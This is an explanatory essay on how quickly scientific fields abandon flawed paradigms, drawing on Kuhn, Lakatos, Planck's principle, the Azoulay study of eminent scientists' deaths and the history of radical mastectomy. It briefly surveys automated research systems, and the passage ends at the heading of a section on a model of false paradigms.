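# How quickly scientific fields abandon flawed paradigms and what automating research would change

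## What it means for a field to abandon a flawed paradigm

Self-correction in science is the process by which a field finds its errors and stops relying on them. Researchers have dropped some mistaken ideas within months and kept others for decades after good evidence had come in against them. Philosophers and historians have argued about the reasons since at least the 1960s. This debate now has practical consequences because AI systems can carry out much of a research project on their own. Many of the standard explanations for slow correction are about scientists, who have careers to protect and defer to famous colleagues. Some of those causes might disappear if software did the research. Other explanations concern the published literature and the quality of the tests, which would affect software too.

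### Paradigms and normal science

The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm starts as an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Lavoisier's chemistry, impressive enough to draw researchers away from competing approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Normal science is the research that builds on it. Students learn the field by working through the same model problems, and afterwards they seldom disagree about fundamentals. Kuhn compared this research to solving puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains the comparison using crosswords and jigsaws, whose solvers expect that a solution exists and that finding it will depend mostly on skill. Scientists have the same expectations, so when a prediction fails, colleagues blame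 the scientist before they blame the theory.

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. In the broad sense that matters for studying error, it means the shared theory, methods and model problems within which a field does its ordinary work. A flawed paradigm is one whose central claim or method is wrong or unsupported, whether or not its users could have known at the time. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn meant his account of paradigms to apply to physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology, and saw no such pattern in the social sciences. Applying the term to psychology or machine learning therefore extends it beyond his intended use, but this does little harm as long as nobody expects those fields to pass through Kuhn's stages of crisis and revolution.

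Every paradigm has anomalies, meaning results that do not fit. Kuhn claimed that, historically, scientists have never dropped a paradigm because of anomalies alone. They wait, patch the theory, or work on something else, and they switch only once a rival is available, so rejecting the old paradigm and accepting a new one are a single decision. This seems right for the big theories of physics, but it fits much of modern biomedicine less well. For example, the claim that vitamin E prevents heart disease has an obvious rival that nobody needs to invent, which is that vitamin E does not prevent it.

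The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked when it is reasonable for scientists to hold on to a theory despite contrary evidence. He objected to Karl Popper's argument that one reproducible contrary result is enough to reject a theory, because by that rule astronomers should have rejected Newton's mechanics many times. Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme instead, which is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction shows only that at least one of these claims or assumptions is false, so researchers may choose to change the belt and keep the hard core.

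Lakatos imagined a planet that strays from its Newtonian orbit. A Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. If telescopes find nothing, perhaps a cloud of dust hides the small planet. If a satellite finds no cloud, perhaps its instruments were at fault. Each explanation keeps the law of gravity unchanged. On Lakatos's account, this differs from stubbornness if each new version predicts something new and at least some of the predictions come true. He called such a programme progressive. A degenerating programme only explains its failures after the event, or makes new predictions that keep turning out false.

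By this standard, it can be reasonable to keep a programme for a long time despite an anomaly, even if the programme later proves wrong. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and they kept the theory until they had Einstein's. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*.

Neither Kuhn's account nor Lakatos's is established. eCampusOntario's *The Laws of Scientific Change* notes that historians and philosophers of science have never, as a community, accepted a general theory of scientific change. Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan complained in 1992 that nobody had systematically tested the models against the historical record. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, sets out this complaint along with several doubts about whether such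 a test could work. Kuhn and Lakatos provide useful vocabulary, but it would be unwise to base predictions on their accounts.

### When does a field abandon something?

Kuhn described the reworking of old theory and old facts as "seldom completed by a single man and never overnight", and was not surprised that historians struggle to date it. The point at which a fact begins to count against a theory can also be hard to date. The phlogiston theory in chemistry held that burning bodies release a substance. Some metals gain weight when roasted, which is hard to explain if they are losing something. A few Islamic chemists already knew this, and several investigators in the seventeenth century concluded that the metal must take something up from the air. Most chemists saw no need for that conclusion, because they did not always treat weight as the measure of how much matter a thing contains. The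 weight gain became a serious objection only in the eighteenth century, as the balance came into wider use, chemists found new ways to capture gases, and Newton's theory of gravity spread.

The end of a paradigm is even harder to date, because its citations, new entrants, grants, textbook coverage and everyday use decline at different rates.

Citations are the easiest evidence of abandonment to count and probably the easiest to misread. A slow decline in citations does not prove resistance, because ideas can fade slowly even when nobody refutes them. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012), which fitted a simple model of growth and decay to research topics, found that new topics spread within a few years and take decades to die away. Counting citations to a critic as progress can also mislead, because the citing papers may still affirm the criticized idea. *Affirmative citation bias in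 scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cite three papers exposing scientific myths, and found that 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and 40 took a negative stance.

Researchers sometimes keep citing flawed work even after stronger signals than a critical paper. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, followed two much-cited 1993 studies that credited vitamin E with large benefits for the heart, and found authors still defending the claim after large randomised trials had contradicted it. According to *Continued use of retracted papers*, citations can continue for more than ten years after a journal retracts a paper.

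Money runs on a slower clock than attention. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, compared the two across 28,504 subfields of biomedicine. They counted a subfield as collapsed when its standardised citations, set against those of two years before, fell into the bottom 0.5% of all such changes. That happened to 4,480 subfields. More than 80% of them went on acknowledging new grants after the collapse, with a median of six such grants by the end of 2019. New funding had peaked before the collapse and then declined only slowly. (A collapse in attention is not a refutation, and some of these subfields may simply have finished their work or gone out of fashion.)

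Practice can outlast belief for perfectly good reasons. When Kuhn wrote, engineers still used Ptolemy's astronomy as an approximation for the positions of the stars, centuries after astronomers had stopped believing it. So "the field took twenty years to give it up" means little until someone names the clock. Comparing one case with another takes three dates:

- when the idea took hold, meaning that a good part of the field had begun to build on it;
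- when decisive contrary evidence appeared, meaning evidence that should have persuaded a competent reader with no stake in the answer;
- when work on the idea fell away, by whichever clock the records allow.

Inertia is anything that keeps a field working on an idea after evidence against it is available. It appears as a delay between the arrival of that evidence and the decline in work on the idea. A long wait for the evidence itself is a different problem, because a field cannot act on the result of a test that nobody has run or yet knows how to run.

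### What might keep a flawed paradigm alive

The candidate sources of inertia are a mixed bag:

- Careers and sunk skills: researchers have spent years on equipment and techniques that are worth little outside the paradigm.
- Prestige and deference: people doubt a famous scientist's claim less, or doubt it more quietly.
- Gatekeeping: believers referee the papers and sit on the grant panels.
- Homophily: evaluators favour people, or work, that share their own paradigm, even when they have nothing to gain.
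- Literature anchoring: new research depends on what is already in print, with its errors and omissions.
- Weak tests: the field has low power, meaning that its tests seldom reject work built on the false paradigm.
- Lack of a replacement: researchers have nothing else to work with.

Planck's principle is the claim that new ideas win because their opponents die, not because anyone persuades them. On this view, the human items in this list matter far more than the others.

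In practice several of them tend to act together. Around 2000 Piero Anversa and collaborators reported that stem cells could regenerate heart muscle after a heart attack. At the group's height, according to Kang and colleagues, its members sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on grant panels of the US National Institutes of Health, and Anversa alone refereed hundreds of papers for *Circulation Research*, more than anyone else in those years. Other laboratories tried to replicate the finding by repeating the studies with new data, and failed. By 2018 journals had retracted more than 30 related papers, amid claims of data fabrication.

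This is a poor guide to ordinary error because it involved fraud. But Kang and colleagues also found that biomedical subfields were more likely to collapse when star scientists had written a larger share of their papers. That complicates the idea that prestige preserves bad ideas, since prestige may first inflate support for an idea and so leave it with more support to lose.

Literature anchoring does not depend on powerful people. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, maps the citations in 51 follow-up studies. Authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while a paper by Åberg and colleagues that questioned whether it works was cited only twice in the network. A trainee surgeon or a piece of software that learned the subject by following references could easily miss that anyone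 had doubts.

### Why slowness is not always a fault

Hindsight makes slow fields look worse than they were. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. People occasionally proposed altering the inverse-square law of gravity, but nobody took the proposals very seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the law was correct and that mathematicians had misapplied it. Copernicus's followers had to wait longer. If the earth circles the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but for nearly three centuries no observer could find the shift because it was too small for any telescope before 1838 to detect.

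Suppose a true idea faces ten independent tests, and each has a one-in-five chance of contradicting it through bad luck or bad technique. The idea has about an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8^10), so a field that gave up at the first contrary result would discard nearly nine in ten such ideas. Even Popper allowed, in a remark that Lakatos quoted back at him, that it is valuable to stick to a theory as long as possible, because otherwise nobody finds out how strong it is.

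The record of Lakatos's test for degenerating programmes gives little reason to think it can tell a field when to abandon one. In 1974 Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating, at least compared with its hereditarian rival. The Flynn effect, reported thirteen years later, is a large difference in scores between parents or grandparents and their own descendants, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the episode "at least a bit embarrassing" for the method.

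The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that if scientists must abandon every research programme labelled "degenerating", they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may continue, the label has no clear purpose. Lakatos answered that philosophers should appraise research and leave the advice to others, and asked only that people in a struggling programme acknowledge its failures. That gives a funding agency little to act on, but it suggests that a fairer complaint against a slow field is that its members ignored contrary results.

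### What automated researchers can do in late 2026

An automated researcher is an AI system that chooses or refines hypotheses, runs experiments or proofs, and reports results with little human help. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an early complete example, The AI Scientist. Given a subfield of machine learning, it generates ideas, searches a database of papers to discard ideas too close to existing work, writes and runs the code, and drafts and reviews the paper. In 2025 the team submitted three manuscripts the system had written to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage but had not edited the text. One manuscript scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team thought none of the three was good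 enough for the main conference.

*AutoResearch AI*, a May 2026 survey of the systems that followed, sorts research into five levels, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where ordinary work needs no human. It places the integrated systems of the time at L2, where software carries out substantial parts of a project and people decide whether the results stand. Those systems were strong at literature search, coding and drafting, but much weaker at validating results, reproducing them and rejecting weak directions. The last weakness matters most here, because abandoning a flawed paradigm means rejecting a direction on a large scale.

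The survey found that autonomy was most advanced in computing and the formal sciences, where a machine can check results quickly and cheaply, and less advanced in laboratory biology, medicine and the social sciences. The underlying models have improved quickly since the spring, so some of the listed weaknesses have probably gone. The difference between fields should last longer, because better software cannot shorten the time patients in a trial take to fall ill or recover.

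## What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies

Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum physics, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up used to it. This is known as Planck's principle, which the economist Paul Samuelson shortened to "science progresses one funeral at a time". Planck's odd example was his own early work on thermodynamics. By his account, it was generally accepted not much more than ten years after his first failed attempts to get a hearing. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposing school, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, who did much to win physicists over, was fourteen years older.

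### Do older scientists hold out longer?

If Planck was right, older scientists should accept a new theory later than younger ones, or never. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested this on British scientists and evolution, starting from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The small minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among the great majority who accepted it within the decade, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they did so. Another study, described in Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, followed the written opinions of 78 scientists over the same ten years and found that age had no influence on acceptance. Age may therefore help explain who never converted, but it explains little about how quickly the field changed its view, because most of the field had converted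 while the holdouts were still alive.

Geology fits Planck's view less well. Geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s, and plate tectonics, in which the continents do move, won general acceptance only some forty years later. Much of that delay came before there was decisive evidence, so inertia does not fully explain it. Wegener had no workable mechanism for moving a continent, and the physicist James Trefil points out that some of Wegener's other claims were false, including the claim that the continents' average elevation would increase over time. Magnetic measurements of the ocean floor began to supply strong evidence in the mid-1960s, and by Trefil's account earth scientists then changed paradigm in less than five years.

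Geologists may even have accepted plate tectonics a little early. The geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the shift, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that most of the community adopted the theory before anyone had demonstrated it. A few major observations seemed to contradict it, and geologists set them aside until someone could explain them.

The sociologist Peter Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists from this period to date each one's switch to the new programme. The few who switched by 1963, when most colleagues still thought moving continents absurd, were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who switched in 1964, the gap was twenty-three years. The gap began to narrow only in 1966, as opinion turned, and then reversed, with younger scientists switching more readily.

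Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unorthodox theory early is professionally risky, and senior scientists can take that risk more safely. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists, who have less invested in the old theory, adopt it faster. Chemists' acceptance of Lavoisier's oxygen theory followed a similar course. Its first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men close to Lavoisier, and younger chemists became quicker than older ones to accept it only after 1785. A study reported by Diverse Education supports Planck and Darwin's view, finding younger scientists "more tolerant of novelty in their work". That fits the later stage of Messeri's account, since much of what the study measured was willingness to try ideas that others had already introduced.

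If Messeri is right, career concerns do more than closed minds to keep scientists in a flawed paradigm, especially scientists with the least job security. This would be a different problem from the one Planck described. Waiting for older scientists to die would not have helped a young geologist in 1962 who privately believed in continental drift and wanted a job.

In all of these cases, the new theory won. If an older generation had suppressed a good idea altogether, nobody could date its acceptance, so it would not appear in the sample. The tests therefore show that scientists in a field can change their minds faster than generations turn over, but not how often they fail to do so.

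### Arrivals, departures and changes of mind

Other studies have supported Planck, and a review by Jones and colleagues called the evidence "generally mixed". Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The balance of opinion in a field can shift because newcomers arrive with other views, because people with the old views leave, or because those who stay change their minds. Some studies count only arrivals and others only departures. Sobchuk and Beheim separate the three with a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to divide up evolutionary change:

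R·Δφ = i(φ_I − φ) − e(φ_E − φ) + r·δ

For a scientific field, φ could be the average share of a scientist's papers that rely on some theory, and Δφ the change in that average between two periods. The rates i, e and r are the numbers of scientists arriving, leaving and remaining, each as a fraction of the original population. φ_I and φ_E are the averages among arrivals and leavers, δ is the average change among those who remain, and R is the new population divided by the old.

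Suppose 100 scientists rely on an old theory in an average of 40% of their papers. Ten who averaged 80% retire, and ten who average 10% replace them. The 90 who stay cut their reliance by an average of two percentage points. Departures then lower the field's average by 4 points (0.1 × 40), arrivals by 3 (0.1 × 30) and changes of mind by 1.8 (0.9 × 2), so it falls to 31.2%. Planck would be mostly right about this invented field, because turnover accounts for 7 of the 8.8 points.

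Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to the topics of 23,162 works of fiction that 6,177 authors published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors contributed more to the change in topics than authors changing their habits, and arrivals contributed almost twice as much as departures. Novelists do not have to revise their topics in light of evidence, so the result only weakly supports Planck's claim about science. Sobchuk and Beheim chose fiction partly because scientists now publish in large teams, which makes it hard to tell whose views a paper expresses.

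### The deaths of 452 eminent life scientists

The best-known modern test, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examines fields after the deaths of individual eminent scientists. Azoulay and his colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had been wrong to focus on revolutions, which are rare and hard to ignore once they arrive. An eminent scientist may have more influence over ordinary research, where no overwhelming new finding settles disputes.

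The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists, roughly 5% of the relevant workforce. Scientists qualified as elite if they had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to a national academy, or had won major awards earlier in their careers. Of these scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at a median age of 61. About 41% died suddenly and 51% after a long illness.

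What happens after a scientist dies is better evidence of their effect on a field than what happens after they retire or change topic. Scientists may retire or change topic because the field is fading, but death is seldom related to a field's prospects.

Azoulay and colleagues defined subfields using papers on which a star was the last author, the position that normally goes to the head of the laboratory in the life sciences. For each such paper from the five years before the star's death, they used the "related articles" function of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index, to collect the most similar papers. The function compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords assigned by professional indexers, and ignores citations and co-authorship. A subfield built from citations would tend to leave out people who worked on the star's problems without citing the star, and these people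 turned out to be important.

The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. He had been last author on twelve papers in the previous five years, so he contributes twelve subfields. One starts from a 1998 paper in *Science* on how budding yeast forms spores, for which the algorithm found 72 related articles. The 452 stars yield 3,076 subfields, averaging about 76 papers each by the year of death. Most are much narrower than what a scientist would call a field.

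For comparison, the team matched each of the star's papers with papers from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of co-authors and citations and were written by eminent scientists of similar age who were still alive. The yeast paper has ten such matches, including one on the hepatitis C virus from the laboratory of the biophysicist Alan Perelson. In total, the matched papers generated 31,142 control subfields, and the team assigned each one the date of death of its matched star.

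**Estimating the effect.** The design is a difference-in-differences: the change in the subfields that lost a star, minus the change in the controls over the same years. The estimating equation is

E[y_it] = exp(β₀ + β₁·After_it + β₂·After_it × Treated_i + f(age_it) + δ_t + γ_i)

where y_it is the number of papers in subfield i in year t. "After" switches from 0 to 1 in the year following the death, or the assigned date for a control, and "Treated" is 1 for subfields that really lost their star. The last three terms absorb the age of the subfield, the calendar year and anything permanent about the subfield. That leaves β₂ as the effect of the death. Azoulay and colleagues excluded the star's own papers from the counts, since those would obviously stop.

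For papers by people who had never written with the star, the estimate of β₂ is 0.082. Because the equation is exponential, the star's death multiplies the expected number of these papers by e^0.082, or 1.0855, an increase of about 8.6%. The standard error is 0.029, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2.5% to 14.9%. For papers with at least one of the star's former co-authors, the estimate is −0.232, so the expected number falls by 20.7% (e^−0.232 = 0.793).

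In the raw data, activity in both groups of subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined. Papers by non-collaborators declined less steeply in the subfields where the star had died, and the 8.6% is the gap between the two groups. In a version of the analysis that used plain counts, the gap was about 0.4 papers a year per subfield, compared with an average of 3.3.

Collaborators initially wrote only about 11% of the papers, so their larger percentage fall affected the total less. Total output rose by 5.2%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also fell for collaborators and rose for everyone else.

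The deaths probably caused these changes. The treated and control subfields followed similar paths before the death and diverged afterwards. The gap widened over the following years and appeared after both sudden and expected deaths.

### New people, mostly on the old questions

The additional papers were unusually influential. Azoulay and colleagues ranked papers by their eventual citations relative to others published the same year. The number of papers by non-collaborators did not increase in the bottom quarter, but it rose by about 13% between the 75th and 95th percentiles, 26% between the 95th and 99th, and 38% in the top 1%. The last figure is the least precise, but the increases grew steadily with citation rank.

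Most of the growth came from outsiders, mainly established scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. The star's existing competitors in the subfield contributed little. Planck expected a new generation to grow up and take over, but these newcomers were of all ages and came from neighboring fields.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited at least some of it did not rise. Papers that did not cite the star rose by 16%, and those that did rose by 8%. The newcomers also tended to cite more recent work. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for a field suffering from literature anchoring, because the people who refreshed the subfield had not started from its literature.

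The study is evidence that eminent people slow the arrival of new approaches, but it does not show that the stars had been wrong. It measured entry, citations and sources, and a subfield can gain new methods without discarding old beliefs. Azoulay and colleagues checked for displaced ideas indirectly, using an index of whether later papers that build on a piece of work still cite its predecessors. If they stop, the work has probably displaced what came before. By that index, the newcomers did not radically disrupt their subfields. Measuring how long a false claim survives its most famous defender would require a sample of subfields whose central claims later failed.

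The age results also fit poorly with Planck's claim. Nearly all of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the estimated effect for those who died old was small and imprecise. If elderly scientists defending the ideas of their youth were the main obstacle, their deaths should have had the largest effect.

Sobchuk and Beheim cite the study as showing that the deaths of key scientists led their subfields to collapse, which is nearly the reverse of its result.

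### Why outsiders stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues found very little evidence that stars use their power over grants and journals to keep rivals out. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel and only three others had edited a journal, too few to have produced an effect across thousands of subfields.

They then split the subfields at the median of each of several characteristics and compared how much non-collaborators' output rose in each half after the star's death. The table converts their coefficients into percentages. The rows on coherence and on the star's collaborators cover only subfields whose star was above the median in citations.

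| Characteristic | Below median | Above median |
|---|---|---|
| Star's publications | 6% | 12% |
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 7% | 13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | 22% | 7% |
| Subfield's tendency to cite itself | 17% | 10% |
| Subfield's tendency to co-author in cliques | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
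| Star's collaborators on NIH panels | 14% | −7% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

The first four rows support the idea that stars deter outsiders. The more eminent the star, the more outsiders entered the field after the death, even though hardly any stars had formal power over entry. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that an eminent scientist's presence alone discourages outsiders, because challenging such a person looks like a poor use of a career. The effect was also largest where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before death, as one would expect if a reputation keeps outsiders away even after the work behind it has slowed.

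The case for deterrence still rests partly on ruling out other explanations. An outsider might avoid a star's subfield out of fear of hostile referees, out of sincere deference, or because a large, well-funded laboratory seems likely to get the interesting results first, which would be a sensible division of labour. The study cannot separate these motives, which matters because fear and deference can protect a mistake, while avoiding a stronger competitor does so only if that competitor is pursuing the wrong idea.

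In the remaining rows, outsiders entered less where the subfield was tightly knit, or where the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels, wrote editorials or received a large share of the funding. The contrast is largest for grant panels, but only about 9% of the subfields fall in the above-median group, and that group's figure of −7% is not distinguishable from zero. The differences between loose and tight-knit subfields were not statistically significant either. All these comparisons are correlational, because nobody assigned collaborators to panels at random.

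Even so, gatekeeping by the star's surviving circle seems better supported than gatekeeping by the star, and it is closer to what critics of Alzheimer's research have alleged about that field. Panel members who simply favor researchers like themselves would produce much the same numbers without any plot to protect a legacy.

Evidence from journals suggests that peer review is not the main barrier. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a 2022 study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers did not substantially disfavour more novel papers. If reviewers were protecting their own ideas, they should have marked such papers down, while editors, with less at stake, should not have. Editors did like novelty more than reviewers did, especially at *Cell*, but reviewers did not show the predicted bias. The study also cites research finding that funding competitions tend to select against novelty.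 Together with the grant-panel result, this suggests that an established circle has more influence over which work gets funded than over which finished papers get published. Journal data also exclude papers that were never written because the grant application failed or the author never applied.

It is harder to say whether science would be better off with less deference to its stars. The newcomers' total output did not rise when they moved into a dead star's subfield, so they were writing these papers instead of others elsewhere. The working-paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), nevertheless concluded that stars who control their fields tend to hold on "a bit too long". By 2019 they were more cautious and declined to draw policy conclusions. They wrote that shared assumptions may help a young field build on its own results, and that the prospect of one day leading a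 field may help persuade scientists to take risks early on.

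## Radical mastectomy and a model of how false paradigms survive

American surgeons used radical mastectomy as their standard treatment for breast cancer from the 1890s to the 1970s. Randomised trials eventually contradicted the theory behind it, which makes it a clearer case than the study of the deaths of star scientists, where nobody knows how many of the scientists had been wrong. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, use the operation to illustrate a mathematical model in which a field can settle on the worse of two paradigms even when its members are only slightly biased.

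### Halsted's theory and the operation it justified

In 1894 William Halsted, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, published the results of fifty operations for breast cancer. The operations removed the whole breast, the chest muscle and the lymph nodes under the arm, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

*Entrenched practices and other biases* (Montini and Graham, 2015) explains the reasoning behind radical mastectomy. Doctors had once regarded breast cancer as a disorder of the blood, which surgery could not cure. Halsted's generation came to see it as a local disease that spread outwards from the breast to the armpit and the chest muscles. If so, a surgeon who removed enough tissue early enough would remove all the cancer. Halsted also feared that cutting through diseased tissue would spread the cancer, so he took everything out in one piece, with a wide margin of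 healthy tissue.

Radical mastectomy was reasonable to try in the 1890s, when women came to surgeons with infected, bleeding tumours up to five inches across. According to the review *Breast Cancer Surgery*, the operation improved control of the cancer around the breast but caused deformity, poor shoulder movement and chronic swelling. Surgeons were wrong to think that removing more of the surrounding tissue would also save more lives.

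Experience did little to correct the mistake, because when a patient's cancer returned, surgeons concluded that they had operated too late or removed too little. Some developed an "extended" radical mastectomy, which also removed lymph nodes near the breastbone. The surgeon who pioneered it in Copenhagen gave it up in 1957 after finding the results no better.

Bland (1981) argued in *The Halsted Mastectomy* that the operation also gave American surgeons a professional advantage over general practitioners at home and the leading German surgeons abroad, and that this may explain the operation's survival better than any scientific principle.

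### The doubters and their evidence

Some surgeons doubted radical mastectomy almost from the start. According to The Scientist, the surgeon Rudolph Matas called the words "complete" and "radical" "anatomical misnomers" in 1898. In the late 1930s the British surgeon Geoffrey Keynes argued that women lived just as long after a simple mastectomy, which removes only the breast, followed by radiotherapy. The Royal Society of Medicine held a meeting in 1948 to settle the matter and invited the Edinburgh radiotherapist Robert McWhirter to defend Keynes's position. According to *No ordinary meeting*, the bad publicity overwhelmed Keynes, and he abandoned the research.

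McWhirter's patients did about as well as those who had radical surgery. In the United States, George Crile Jr. of the Cleveland Clinic took up the smaller operation and published a first report in 1961. *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, a review from around 1981, reports that five-year survival in Crile's work was 71% after radical mastectomy, 82% after simple mastectomy alone and 73% after simple mastectomy with radiotherapy. But Crile had not assigned patients to operations at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

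Supporters of the radical operation had their own comparison, in which 70% of patients survived ten years after radical mastectomy and 39% after simple mastectomy. It was much less reliable than Crile's because the simple mastectomy patients came from another city and a much earlier period, when the cancers were larger.

Akerlof and Michaillat treat Crile's figures as a high-power test that surgeons ignored. This seems to overrate his evidence, and a surgeon in 1961 could reasonably have asked for a randomised trial. The surgeons' opposition to such a trial is harder to defend. Doctors in Copenhagen had already randomised 666 women between 1951 and 1957 to either the extended operation or simple mastectomy with radiotherapy. Survival was similar, although the published results covered only 415 of the women. When an American trial began, leading cancer surgeons fought it, and the editor of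 the American Cancer Society's journal compared such trials to "scientific Russian roulette".

### Fisher's trials

Bernard Fisher, a surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, believed that breast cancer had often spread through the body by the time anyone found it. If so, the extent of surgery around the breast should make little difference to survival. Fisher led a group of hospitals that tested the idea in two large trials, B-04 and B-06.

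B-04 began in 1971. The investigators compared three treatments in 1,079 women whose armpit nodes seemed free of cancer on examination: radical mastectomy, removal of the breast alone with radiotherapy, and removal of the breast alone with later removal of the nodes if cancer appeared there. Another 586 women, whose nodes seemed cancerous, had either radical mastectomy or removal of the breast alone with radiotherapy.

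*Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) reported the final results and found no significant difference in survival in either part of the trial. In the first part, women who had only the breast removed died at 1.03 times the rate of those who had the radical operation (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.23). The ratio was 1.08 for those who also had radiotherapy, and 1.06 in the second part. The trial could not rule out a survival difference of a few percentage points, but a difference that small could not easily justify removing the chest muscles.

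B-04 also tested Halsted's theory more directly. *Conservative Axillary Surgery May Prevent Arm Lymphedema without Increasing Axillary Recurrence* reports that, of the women in the first part whose nodes were removed, 44.6% had cancer in them. Because the women were assigned to treatments at random, a similar proportion of those who kept their nodes presumably had cancer in them. Yet only 18.5% of the women whose nodes were neither removed nor irradiated later needed them removed, and this group lived about as long as the others. If cancer spread in the orderly way Halsted described, leaving diseased nodes in place should have caused many deaths.

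B-06, which began in 1976, tested whether surgeons needed to remove the breast. It compared total mastectomy with lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and a margin of normal tissue, with or without radiotherapy. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy, and lumpectomy* (2002) covers 1,851 women. Cancer returned in the same breast in 39.2% of those who had lumpectomy alone and 14.3% of those who also had radiotherapy. Even so, the death rates of the two lumpectomy groups were 1.05 and 0.97 times that of the mastectomy group, and neither difference was statistically significant.

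### How quickly surgeons changed

The number of radical mastectomies in the United States rose every year until 1968 and then fell quickly. The table combines the 1968 survey that Akerlof and Michaillat cite, polls and case counts from *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, hospital discharge records that Kleinman and colleagues analysed, and figures for 500 hospitals from *Treating early-stage breast cancer*.

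| Date | Measure | Radical mastectomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Share of breast cancer operations, from a survey | 86% |
| 1971 | New Jersey surgeons who preferred it | 83% |
| 1972 | Share of 15,132 newly diagnosed cases | 45% |
| 1972–74 | Share of women discharged after a mastectomy | 49% |
| 1977 | New Jersey surgeons who performed it | 37% |
| 1978–80 | Share of women discharged after a mastectomy | 14% |
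| 1981 | Share of early-stage cases at 500 hospitals | 8.7% |
| 1987 | Share of early-stage cases at 500 hospitals | 2.3% |

The 1968 and 1972 figures use different measures, so the apparent collapse between them may be partly an artefact. The discharge records use one measure throughout and show the operation losing most of its share in about six years.

Fisher's team released two-year results on 30 September 1974. First Lady Betty Ford had undergone a radical mastectomy two days earlier, and reporters packed the hall, according to The Cancer Newsletter. The team published its main report in 1981. By then most surgeons had switched, usually to the "modified" radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and most of the armpit nodes but spares the main chest muscle. The modified operation's share of discharges rose from 29% to 64% in the same six years.

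The length of the delay therefore depends on which evidence counts as decisive. If it was Crile's in 1961, surgeons took ten to fifteen years to respond, but if it was the 1981 report, they changed course before the decisive evidence arrived. Most of the operation's eighty years passed without a good test. Randomised trials were unknown for the first half of that time, but from the 1950s surgeons were largely responsible for the lack of a test.

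Montini and Graham treat evidence as only a secondary cause of what followed. Surgeons could switch to the modified operation without giving up surgery, and mammography was finding smaller tumours, for which the radical operation was harder to justify. Patients also started to refuse it. History News Network's *The Pursuit of a Cure for Breast Cancer* describes how the patient and journalist Rose Kushner took the argument to newspapers, medical meetings and Congress.

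Lumpectomy spread more slowly. The first results of B-06 appeared in 1985, but at the 500 hospitals breast-conserving surgery was used in only 14.5% of early-stage cases in 1987. California Healthline's *Are Patients Getting Unnecessary Care?* reports a figure of 44% in a sample from 1994, and in another large database it was nearly 65% across 1998 to 2011. Surgeons earned more from a mastectomy, which may have slowed the change. But radiotherapy after a lumpectomy took about 25 daily visits, and in Canada more than half of the women who lived at least an hour and a half from a radiotherapy centre had a mastectomy, which was probably a sensible choice for some of them.

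### The model

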